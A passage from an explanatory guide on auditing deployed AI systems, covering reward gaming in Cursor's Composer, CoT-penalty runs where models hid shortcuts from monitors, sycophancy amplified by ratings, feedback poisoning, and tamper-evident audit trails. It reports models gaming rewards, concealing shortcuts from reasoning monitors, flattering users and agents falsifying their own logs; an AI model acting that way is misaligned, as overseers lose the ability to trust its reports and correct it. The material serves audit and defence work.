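Tab and Composer could both get a reward of zero by doing nothing. This was intended in Tab, because a programmer loses little when no suggestion appears, but a Composer user who has asked for a finished piece of work loses a great deal when it does nothing.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on a live product gives a model more ways to game its reward, because every step from data collection to scoring may contain a loophole. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. In a live product, each attempt at gaming "essentially becomes a bug report", because real users want working code and will object if they don't get it.

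An audit by Cursor provides evidence for the first half of this argument. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reports that Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard set of software-repair tasks. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieving a known fix instead of working one out. Retrieval would rarely work on a customer's private code, which usually has no published fix.

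The second half depends on a condition that Jackson and colleagues state: a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want". It did not in either of Composer's tricks. They report that monitoring revealed the excess of clarifying questions, and they do not mention any complaints from users. That is unsurprising, since a question looks considerate, and a programmer who gets one cannot know, without counts from thousands of conversations, that the model now asks more often than it did last week.

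The GPT-4o update is the clearest counterexample. Real users tried the model and liked it, so their reactions made the fault look like an improvement. Composer probably differs in how soon its users can tell whether a response was good. They usually respond within an hour of an edit, and code that doesn't run is hard to ignore. Someone who receives praise for a bad business plan may not learn that it was bad until they have lost their money. Even in programming, a security flaw can stay hidden for months, and by then training will have rewarded the model because the user kept the edit.

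Cursor's argument is therefore reasonable for faults that users notice quickly and react to in a way the system records as negative. The retailer's customers would soon object to a wrong delivery date. They would be less likely to notice that the chatbot had omitted a cheaper product, and they would give it good ratings for promising an unauthorised refund.

Better models may reduce the problem. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a deployer's own training can undo this improvement, just as it can weaken refusals.

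### A penalty in the wrong place

Penalising a model for gaming can also teach it to conceal what it does. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that reasoning for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

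Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty could reach the model's reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. As it went on, terms connected with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run in which the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention fewer of them.

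A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. But if the suspicious features rose in line with the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number it took without mentioning them would have risen from about 11 to 46.

OpenAI made a similar mistake to Google's. Models that scored the training attempts of several recent OpenAI models had access to the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning of the models being trained. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found no clear damage, but such evidence can't exclude damage too small to detect. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the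 CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses the same mistake at Anthropic, where about 8% of training episodes exposed the reasoning to the reward and nobody noticed for a long time.

Few deployers train a model's reasoning, but many could make a similar mistake. Suppose the retailer's chatbot adds a note for staff whenever it can't find a policy, and the retailer scores transcripts, including the notes. Conversations with a note will tend to get low scores because the customer didn't get an answer. The chatbot may learn to leave out the note and guess.

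An auditor can check for this by taking 100 scored transcripts, changing only the reasoning or the internal notes, and scoring them again. If the scores change more than they do when the auditor rescores unchanged transcripts, the reward depends on text it should ignore.

### Auditing a loop

Suppose the retailer plans to retrain its chatbot every month using customers' ratings and a record of which problems were solved. It counts a problem as solved if the customer doesn't phone within 24 hours.

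The auditor first establishes what the signals measure by following a few real conversations from the customer's screen to the final score. Not phoning is an unreliable sign that the chatbot helped, because customers who give up don't phone either, and the chatbot could improve its score by making the phone number harder to find. The auditor should try to list such tricks before training starts, by asking how a chatbot could earn each reward by doing as little as possible or by deceiving customers.

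Next, the auditor checks why the system dropped conversations. If customers had 10,000 conversations in a month and 7,000 reached the training data, the team should be able to give a reason for each of the other 3,000, such as a crash, a timeout or a transfer to a human. The auditor compares these numbers across topics and months. A sudden rise in crashes during refund disputes could be an ordinary software fault, or it could be the retailer's version of Composer's broken calls. Either way, someone should investigate before the next round of training.

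To find out which signals outweigh others, the auditor needs pairs of answers in which one is clearly better, such as an honest refusal of a refund and a friendly promise of one that breaks the policy. The team calculates the full reward for both answers, then recalculates it leaving out one signal at a time. If the friendly promise scores higher only when ratings are included, the ratings have too much weight. This takes an afternoon and requires no model training. The test should include all the planned changes together, because OpenAI's changes had each looked good separately.

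At least one measure of quality has to stay outside the feedback loop. The retailer could have staff compare a random sample of answers with the current policy each month, without seeing the customers' ratings. The training team must not use the results as a reward signal, and it shouldn't see which answers were in the sample. Even then, the measure loses some of its independence over time, because a team that keeps releasing whichever version scores best is selecting for that score. Using new questions each month slows this down. Customers' ratings can still help the team find faults, but someone needs to check separately who gives them and whether anyone is manipulating them.

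Finally, the auditor asks who can stop a release and what evidence that person needs. It should be someone whose performance the company doesn't judge by customer ratings. Testers' doubts should be enough to delay a release, even if the testers can't yet explain them. The team can use the delay to test those doubts with a measurement. If two testers find the new chatbot oddly eager to please, an employee can write 50 questions in which the customer is wrong and count how often each version agrees with the customer. OpenAI's testers had given the company a reason to run such a test before the April release.

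In a loop as fast as Cursor's, no person can approve every version, so software has to halt releases when the independent measure falls or the amount of dropped data jumps. It should also halt training, because users keep reacting to a faulty version while it is live. If they liked the fault, as many did in OpenAI's A/B test, the next round of training will bring it back unless someone removes those reactions first.

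## How is the feedback itself checked?

Like any other training data, ratings can be unrepresentative, mistaken or planted. Users choose whether to rate an answer, and most don't. An auditor therefore has to find out who rates answers, what they reward, and whether anyone is trying to manipulate the ratings.

### Who rates

Suppose 90% of the retailer's customers are satisfied with the chatbot, and dissatisfied customers are three times as likely to rate it. Of 10,000 customers, 9,000 are satisfied and 2% of them click thumbs-up, which gives 180 positive ratings. The other 1,000 are dissatisfied and 6% of them click thumbs-down, which gives 60 negative ones. Only 75% of the ratings are positive. In general, if *s* is the share of satisfied customers and dissatisfied ones are *k* times as likely to rate:

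observed positive share = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

A team that treats the 75% as the true share of satisfied customers will think that one customer in four is unhappy, when the real figure is one in ten. The observed share can also change even if the answers stay the same. If the retailer moves the rating buttons to a place where satisfied customers notice them too, *k* might fall from 3 to 2, and the positive share would rise to 82%. If the retailer released a new prompt in the same week, the team would probably credit the prompt for the rise.

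*From Metrics to Meaning*, by Zhao, Patterson and colleagues, reports that users of a production chatbot at Amazon rated 58 of its 1,413 answers in February, 48 of them negatively, and 212 of 6,616 in March, 181 of them negatively. To find out whether an update between the two months had helped, the team compared 134 ratings directly, adjusting for differences between users. The comparison suggested that satisfaction had risen. The team then trained a statistical model to predict ratings from six automated quality scores. Its predictions for about 3,300 answers, most of them unrated, suggested that satisfaction had fallen.

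Both results were statistically significant. The second is a good reason not to rely on the first, but it doesn't prove that the update did harm, because it depends on the assumption that people who don't rate answers would judge an answer of a given quality the same way as people who do.

### Correcting for who rates

The simplest remedy is to ask a random sample of customers. Suppose the retailer asks for a rating after 500 randomly chosen conversations, 300 customers reply, and 270 of them (90%) are satisfied. If the 200 who did not reply were all dissatisfied, the share satisfied across all 500 would be 54%, and if they were all satisfied it would be 94%. The retailer should report this range along with the 90%, and make the question short enough that most people answer it.

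The survey also gives an estimate of *k*. Satisfied customers outnumber dissatisfied ones 9 to 1 in the survey and 3 to 1 among those who volunteer a rating, so dissatisfied customers are about three times as likely to volunteer. The retailer can use this estimate to correct its ordinary ratings between surveys. It needs a new survey whenever it changes the rating buttons or starts serving different customers.

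Reweighting corrects for topics that attract too many ratings. Suppose 80% of the retailer's 10,000 conversations concern deliveries and 20% concern refund disputes:

| | Conversations | Ratings | Positive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Deliveries** | 8,000 | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| **Refund disputes** | 2,000 | 200 | 80 (40%) |

The raw positive share is 152 out of 280, or 54%. Weighting each topic by its share of conversations gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. A model trained on all these ratings would learn mainly from disputes, which account for 71% of the ratings but only a fifth of the conversations.

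Reweighting by topic does not help if, within each topic, dissatisfied customers are more likely to leave a rating. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested this by simulating sparse ratings on a public dataset with known quality scores. The plain average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. The paper's corrected estimate was wrong by 4 to 13 points, but it needed rough outside knowledge of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Without that knowledge, similar methods were still wrong by 22 to 33 points.

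Different situations can produce the same ratings, so more computing can't solve this problem. A positive share of 75% could mean that 90% of customers are satisfied and *k* is 3, or that 75% are satisfied and everyone is equally likely to rate. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest a company can get the missing information from its own counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Those counts depend on answer quality as well as on who responds, so a random survey is a safer source.

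### The case that people reward flattery

Even representative ratings can reward the wrong behaviour. Many researchers think human feedback trains models to flatter, and there is good evidence for this.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from a human preference dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and measured how well each feature predicted which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability that people would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points, and people also rewarded truthfulness.

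*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,604 participants either read a model's answers about a personal conflict or chatted with a model about one. Participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than answers that didn't simply take the user's side. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, although it made them less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (10% less in the experiment that used their own conflicts).

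The effect doesn't extend to every kind of flattery. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's view of the situation.

A small preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. Companies often use ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer and supplies the reward signal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the size of this effect in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with a user's false belief earns the same reward, and every answer that corrects it earns *d* less. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(*βd*), where *β* measures how strongly training favours high rewards.

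Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time and *d* is 0.5. With *β* = 2, the odds of agreement rise from 30:70 to about 82:70, so the model agrees 54% of the time. With *β* = 4, it agrees 76% of the time, although the ratings are the same.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For about 30–40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user earned a higher average reward than those that corrected the user. When the researchers generated more answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, that answer became more likely to agree with the user on these questions and less likely to on the rest. Whether training makes a product more sycophantic therefore depends partly on what its users ask.

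### When is agreement warranted?

If people prefer answers that agree with them, part of the reason may be that those answers are correct. For example, a chatbot should agree with a customer who correctly says that her refund is late. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the preference for agreement from the preference for correct answers.

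Their grader is a language model that first labels each claim in the user's message as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, unverifiable, or a matter of religion or values. It also estimates how open the user is to correction and how much harm a wrong response could do. It then rates the answer from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The answer counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

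The team applied the grader to 41,783 examples from three datasets. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic published, paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people vote between two answers, usually from different models. Community Alignment collected choices from people in five countries to study differences in values. In the table, each gap is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less so:

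| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Preferred answer more agreeable** | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| **Equally agreeable** | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| **Less agreeable** | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Gap, all claims** | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| **Gap, valid factual claims** | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| **Gap, contested moral or interpersonal claims** | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
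| **Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims** | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and mostly appears where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user is right. The preferred answer was slightly more likely to contain inappropriate agreement, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

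That is a fair summary of the averages, but it understates the problem in Chatbot Arena, where the gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims is larger than the gap for either kind of valid claim that the study reports by subject. This group includes cases where a user describes treating a friend badly and asks for reassurance.

The Community Alignment figures also need some care, because the study reports only that each group has more than 100 pairs. With just over 100 pairs, the margin of error would be about ±14 points, so −2.3 could easily be chance, while +23.4 could not. Among American participants, the gap for invalid factual claims was +10.1. Three of the study's authors also helped to create Community Alignment, so a replication by another team would be useful.

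### How good is the grader?

Three of the authors labelled 299 answers and discussed their disagreements, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 275 (92%). In all 24 mismatches, the grader reported inappropriate agreement and the majority did not. The grader also matched expert labels on 92 of 99 other examples that were not in its instructions. These results suggest it catches most real cases but raises some false alarms.

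Different graders agree less with one another. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other models, kappa between pairs of graders was only 0.39 to 0.52 when judging inappropriate agreement, and 0.29 to 0.41 when judging which answer was more agreeable. All three graders still found a positive overall gap in every dataset. The direction of the overall result is therefore more reliable than any single label or small group.

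Researchers also dispute what such graders measure. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed five common ways of measuring sycophancy and found that none tested whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. They recommend a term such as "agreeableness bias" when a study hasn't tested this. For a deployer, though, whether the customer was right usually matters more than whether the answer sounded like flattery.

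### Does human feedback cause sycophancy?

The Meta study weakens the general claim that people reward flattery, but it doesn't show that training on ratings is safe. The team didn't train a model on the preferences they examined, so they did not measure the amplification that Shapira and colleagues describe. The study also can't rule out that a model learns to agree with everyone from data in which most users happen to be right, a possibility that Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise themselves.

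Sycophancy also has causes other than human feedback. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Some forms of sycophancy increased during that training, but using the same reward model to choose answers reduced other forms.

A deployer's own ratings may be worse than those from a research dataset. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, because they may hold the same mistaken belief that the question contains. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where people vote on their own conversations, is consistent with this, but the three datasets differ in many other ways. Customers who click thumbs-up are nearly always rating answers to their own questions, as were the users whose ratings contributed to the faulty GPT-4o update.

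### Automated judges and user profiles

A deployer could have a language model score the answers instead of users, but this can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to reward agreement, and had a Claude model write scoring criteria for each. The model's instructions did not mention sycophancy, but its criteria for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

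The team trained some copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with criteria that emphasised each value and others with criteria that emphasised its opposite. The first copies agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of answers and the second in 36.93%, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. With neutral criteria the rate was 37.89%. The difference was only 0.34 points after ten training steps but kept growing until the experiment ended at 1,000 steps, so a short trial could have missed it. When the team chose 20 values at random instead, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. An auditor should therefore read a judge's criteria line by line, like a system prompt, and look for instructions that reward validation or penalise disagreement.

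A product's memory of its users had a larger effect. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before each message raised the rate of such agreement by 6.97 points on average. The rate rose for every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. When a long conversation separated the user's own profile from the message, the rate was only 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than with no profile or conversation.

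These profiles described synthetic people with clearer preferences than most real customers express, so the effect is probably smaller in a live product. All the messages were in English. A retailer that stores customer profiles should still analyse those conversations separately, because otherwise it may blame the ratings for a problem the profiles cause.

### Hostile ratings

Some people may rate answers in order to change the model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that an ordinary user could plant false claims in a model that learns from feedback, using only prompts and votes. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a standard check before release would not have revealed the problem.

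The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share of the total, as Souly and colleagues also found for poisoned training documents. An organisation with a large product can't assume that ratings from millions of honest users will cancel out those from a few dishonest ones.

The experiments used two small open-weight models and simulated the feedback process. The planted claims appeared much more often when the model had to choose between two statements than when it answered freely. For invented facts, free answers changed only when the team used far more hostile ratings. Hillel and colleagues could not test the safeguards of commercial products, so the risk to a large, well-defended service is unknown. A small company that trains directly on unfiltered thumbs-up clicks has more reason to worry.

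### Checking the retailer's ratings

The first check is to compare ratings according to whether the customer was right. Employees take a random sample of rated conversations for each topic and use the order records and current policy to decide who was right, without seeing the rating. For refund disputes, the share of positive ratings might look like this:

| | Chatbot agreed | Chatbot disagreed |
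|---|---:|---:|
| **Customer was right** | 90% | 30% |
| **Customer was wrong** | 85% | 40% |

The ratings favour the correct response when the customer was right, but they favour the incorrect response by 45 percentage points when the customer was wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend reweighting such groups before training, but giving less weight to the conversations where the customer was wrong (the second row) would only reduce the damage. The retailer should instead replace the customers' ratings of those conversations with its employees' judgements of whether the answer was correct.

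The organisation can also have people who weren't involved rate a sample of the same answers. If these outsiders prefer corrections far more often than customers do, a likely reason is that the customers have a stake in the dispute, and the outsiders' ratings would be better training data for that topic.

To guard against manipulation, the retailer needs to limit how many ratings it counts from one account. Suppose 300 of its 2,000 monthly ratings come from a single account. If the retailer counts at most five from any account, and no other account exceeds that limit, this account's share falls from 15% to 0.3%. The limit should be a fixed number of ratings rather than a percentage because of what Hillel and colleagues found. An attacker can get around the limit by opening more accounts, so the retailer might train only on ratings from customers who have bought something.

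An auditor should also look for clusters, such as many ratings of nearly identical conversations, or a group of new accounts that all approve the same unusual claim. The methods that find near-duplicates in a fine-tuning dataset can also find these. Many clusters will have innocent causes. For example, a faulty batch of headphones can produce hundreds of similar complaints in a day. Someone should read the conversations before excluding them, and check any factual claim they share against the company's documents.

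The retailer should keep a trusted set of ratings from employees who have checked the answers. It can train one copy of the model on these alone and another on all the ratings, then ask both the same broad list of questions. If the claim that a product is waterproof appears only in the second copy's answers, the customers' ratings are the likely source. This comparison finds false claims only on subjects the questions cover, so the list should change each time and include products few people ask about.

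When a model's behaviour changes unexpectedly, the team has to find the ratings responsible. It can do this only if each training example is still linked to its conversation, account, date and model version. The team searches for rated conversations about the same subject and retrains the earlier model without those ratings. It also trains a control model, leaving out the same number of randomly chosen ratings instead. If the behaviour disappears in the first model but not in the control, the ratings on that subject probably caused it, and the retailer can release the model trained without them.

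## What records should an audit leave?

An auditor can trace a bad answer to the prompt or ratings behind it only if someone recorded them at the time. A deployer needs three kinds of record, and each answers a different question:

| Record | Question it answers | When to write it |
|---|---|---|
| **Snapshot**, such as a model card | What is this model or dataset, and what is it for? | At each release |
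| **Audit trail** | What changed, when, and who approved it? | At every change |
| **Audit report** | Did the product meet the criteria, and who has to fix what? | After each audit |

### Snapshots

A model card is a short document that describes a model's capabilities, training data, test results and limitations, much as a datasheet describes a dataset. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), proposes a standard template for each. The model template has eight fields: identifying details, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Only the identifying details are required, so a card can follow the template and still be of little use to a deployer.

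Snapshots also go out of date. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that a card presented as current describe the latest version and include the date it was last updated. They acknowledge that a more thorough card is harder to keep up to date. A company should keep the old cards too, because an auditor investigating an answer from May needs the card that applied in May.

The NIST draft covers only a model's architecture and weights. It leaves out filters, and it postpones documentation of whole systems because practice there is less mature. A deployer that works mainly through prompts therefore has to design its own snapshot. The version it saves before each prompt change already contains most of what the snapshot needs, and the team can add the product's intended use, known weaknesses and latest test results.

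### What goes into an audit trail

Even a complete set of snapshots would not show who approved the changes between them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a running log that links technical changes to the people who authorised them.

One scenario is a hypothetical bank whose chatbot, BankGPT, answers customers' questions about mortgages. The bank fine-tunes a provider's model on old customer-service transcripts and its own mortgage policies, connects it to a catalogue of current rates, and releases it to some of its web and mobile users. Human loan officers still make the lending decisions. Months later, a customer who followed the chatbot's guidance complains because the bank's underwriters found the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile.

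The bank has to establish which model, prompt and settings were live during that conversation, who had approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many companies, according to Ojewale and colleagues, investigators would have to piece this together from experiment records, release logs, configuration files and emails. An audit trail puts it in one place, with entries from every stage:

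| Stage | What the log records |
|---|---|
| **Pre-training** (by the provider) | Sources and licences of the data, filtering, training setup, test results, and the decision to release |
| **Choosing a model** | The exact version, how the company obtained it, licence limits, intended and excluded uses, and an owner |
| **Adapting and testing it** | Versions of the fine-tuning data, preference data, prompts and search index, test results and what they covered, and the decision to launch |
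| **Deployment** | Where and when each version went live, its prompt, settings and filters, which users got it, and who can change it or roll it back |
| **Operation** | Amount of use, routine checks, complaints and incidents, and the response to each |

Software can write most of these entries, but people have to record their own decisions. Ojewale and colleagues give these decisions separate entries, of three types. An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset or a wider launch. A risk waiver permits a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is someone's statement that a condition holds, for example that the licences allow training. Each entry records the person responsible, the reason, and the decision's scope and conditions.

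BankGPT's risk committee might approve the model to explain mortgages but not to recommend them, and waive the test of its Spanish answers for 60 days. If those conditions are recorded only in an email, an engineer who edits the prompt six months later may never see them.

All entries have the same basic fields: an entry ID, the time, the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event, the IDs of the model, dataset and deployment concerned, and free-form details. An auditor can use the deployment ID to collect every entry about one deployment. Prompts have no ID field and go under "details", so a deployer should add one.

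### How hashes expose an edit

Each entry also has two fields containing hashes, which make later edits detectable. Hashes are the short fingerprints that also help to find duplicate records. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a string of 64 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a very different one.

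The hash of entry *n* depends on the entry's own content, *e*ₙ, and on the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the word "GENESIS" instead. Suppose BankGPT's log contains four entries (the hashes are invented and shortened to four characters):

| Entry | Date | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March | **Approval:** the risk committee approves model 3 with prompt 7, for explaining mortgages only | GENESIS | 7c1e |
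| 2 | 4 March | **Deployment:** model 3 and prompt 7 go live for 10% of web users | 7c1e | b093 |
| 3 | 20 May | **Configuration change:** prompt 8 replaces prompt 7 | b093 | 42da |
| 4 | 2 June | **Approval:** the head of digital channels approves prompt 8 | 42da | e865 |

Someone might change the date of entry 3 to 3 June to hide that prompt 8 went live before its approval. An auditor's software checks the log by recomputing every hash from the beginning. Entries 1 and 2 match their stored hashes, but entry 3 now produces, say, 91c7 instead of 42da. If whoever changed the date also replaces the stored hash with 91c7, the mismatch moves to entry 4, which still lists 42da as its previous hash. The check would also detect the deletion of entry 3, because entry 4 would then follow entry 2, whose hash is b093.

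### Which prompt was live on 27 May?

Suppose the conversation took place on 27 May and the complaint arrived in September. After checking the chain, a reviewer works through four steps:

1. Find the deployment. The bank's usage records show that the customer used the web version and was among the 10% with access to BankGPT.

2. Ignore everything after 27 May, and find the latest entry that set each component. Entry 2 gives model 3, and entry 3 gives prompt 8.

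3. Retrieve the saved text of prompt 8. If entry 3 includes a hash of that text, the reviewer can confirm that nobody has altered it since. The text contains a new line telling the chatbot to suggest the most suitable mortgage.

4. Look for an earlier approval that covers this model and prompt. Entry 1 covers only prompt 7, and only for explaining mortgages. Entry 4 covers prompt 8 but came six days after the conversation.

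Prompt 8 therefore ran for 13 days without a recorded approval. Software could catch such cases. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring approval before any deployment. That rule would have missed prompt 8, though, because their scheme classes a prompt edit as a configuration change. The bank needs the rule to cover both deployments and configuration changes.

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events and not their causes, so the log does not show that prompt 8 caused the bad advice. The chatbot might have given the same advice under prompt 7, or the fault might lie in the fine-tuning data. If the bank has kept both prompts, it can investigate by putting the customer's questions to the chatbot many times with each one.

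### Who holds the last hash?

A hash chain gives much less protection against someone who controls the whole log. That person could change the date of entry 3 and recompute the hashes of entries 3 and 4, and the altered chain would pass the check. The chain would also pass if they deleted entry 4. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system, explains that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the hashes confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but this is true only if the auditor can compare the log with something outside it.

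The verifier in *BioFirewall* can check the log against a separately stored copy of its latest hash and entry count. The bank could easily email the hash and count to an outside auditor every night, so that anyone who later rewrote the log would have to alter the auditor's copy as well. Someone could still tamper with an entry before the nightly email, so important approvals should trigger an email immediately.

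### Missing entries

Hashes can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding agent that records its own runs. They added a hash chain, then made aider falsify its record while writing it. Aider left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

They also found unintended gaps in the records. SWE-agent, another coding agent, rejects replies that contain more than one tool call, and it recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one other reason, its records lacked some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs.

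Careful reading is a poor defence against tampering with records. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them. Panels of three people detected 37% of the altered records, and Claude Sonnet 5 detected 49%. Keeping a second log outside the agent worked far better. On a different set of runs, comparing that log with the agent's own record exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms in 84 clean records.

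A deployer may already have a second log to compare with the audit trail. The provider's bill can show how much BankGPT used the model, and the bank's servers can save the final text of a sample of requests. If a saved request contains a prompt that matches no entry in the trail, someone changed the prompt without recording it.

*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes another approach, a system that permits an agent's action only after safely storing the record of its decision. This would suit prompt releases, which can usually wait if the log is down. If it were applied to every answer, the chatbot would go offline whenever logging failed.

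Missing entries also limit what an auditor can conclude. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that one confirmed exception contradicts a claim such as "someone approves every prompt before release". To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the log includes every prompt that ran. When a necessary record is missing, the auditor gives Zhao's verdict of "undecidable" and names the record that would have settled the question.

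Even the case that prompt 8 was an unauthorised change depends on the approval log being complete. The head of digital channels might have approved the prompt by email on 19 May, in which case the bank would have a record-keeping failure instead. That is less serious but still belongs in the audit report.

It is also unclear how well an audit trail would work in a real company. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library as a proof of concept. It logs fine-tuning runs and requests to a live model, lets people enter their decisions, and checks the chain. They did not test it in a working organisation, so nobody knows whether busy managers would record their waivers, or whether auditors could find what they need among millions of entries.

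Computing overhead is unlikely to prevent organisations from keeping these records. In *AuditableLLM*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that a similar log of fine-tuning updates added 3.4 milliseconds to each training step, a slowdown of 5.7%.

### Keeping evidence without exposing customers

The best evidence about the complaint is the conversation, but people who ask about mortgages reveal their income, debts and family circumstances. A permanent log of such conversations would be a serious privacy risk, and a log that nobody can edit makes it hard to delete a customer's data on request. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing metadata instead of text where possible, redacting personal details, and recording who reads the log. They also warn that companies should not use logging as an excuse for surveillance of workers or users.

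Their library stores a hash of each request and answer. *Agent Audit Trail*, an individual's unadopted proposal to the IETF for a common log format, also uses hashes for privacy. The bank can use the hash to confirm that a customer's exact copy of the chat is genuine, but if nobody kept a copy, it cannot use the hash to find out what the chatbot advised.

Hashing doesn't fully protect short texts. There are only a billion possible nine-digit Social Security numbers, so a computer can quickly hash them all and look for a match. A keyed hash, which mixes a secret into the calculation, prevents this as long as the secret stays safe.

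Most deployers would do better to keep conversations in a separate encrypted store and put only a keyed hash of each one in the audit trail. They can then delete a conversation without breaking the trail's hash chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a related design that encrypts the content of every entry and lets the company disclose entries to an auditor one at a time.

The law may limit how long a company can keep conversations, or require it to keep some records for a minimum period. Within those limits, the bank should consider how long complaints take to arrive. If it deletes conversations after 30 days, it can't read the one from 27 May when the customer complains in September. It can keep prompts and approvals much longer, since they contain little personal data.

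Trade secrets create a similar problem between companies. BankGPT's answers could change because the provider updated the underlying model, but the provider is unlikely to show its log to every customer. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that it instead publish a signed reference with the location and ID of the relevant entry, and a few harmless details such as the model's version number and hash. The digital signature lets the bank's auditor connect the two logs by showing who issued the reference and that nobody has altered it, but it doesn't prove that the provider's entry is true.

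### The audit report

The audit trail is evidence that auditors still have to compare with the criteria, and they must then report what they find. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) publishes standards for audits of public programmes, and much of its advice also suits a deployer. GAO's *Report Content* tells auditors to describe the scope, criteria and methods, explain how any sample relates to the whole, and disclose any records they could not obtain. They should also name important matters they did not examine if readers might assume they had.

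The first page of BankGPT's report might look like this:

| Item | BankGPT audit, 25 September |
|---|---|
| **Scope** | The web chatbot, from 4 March to 31 August |
| **Versions examined** | Model 3 with prompts 7 and 8 |
| **Criteria** | The lending policy in force since January, the bank's rules for changing prompts, and error limits set before testing |
| **Method and sample** | All entries in the audit trail, a random 300 of the 6,000 training answers about affordability, and 120 rated conversations |
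| **Auditors and access** | Two employees from outside the chatbot team, with full access to the prompts and fine-tuning data but not to the provider's model |
| **Not examined** | The mobile app, answers in Spanish, and the provider's training data |
| **Valid until** | The model, prompt or lending policy changes |

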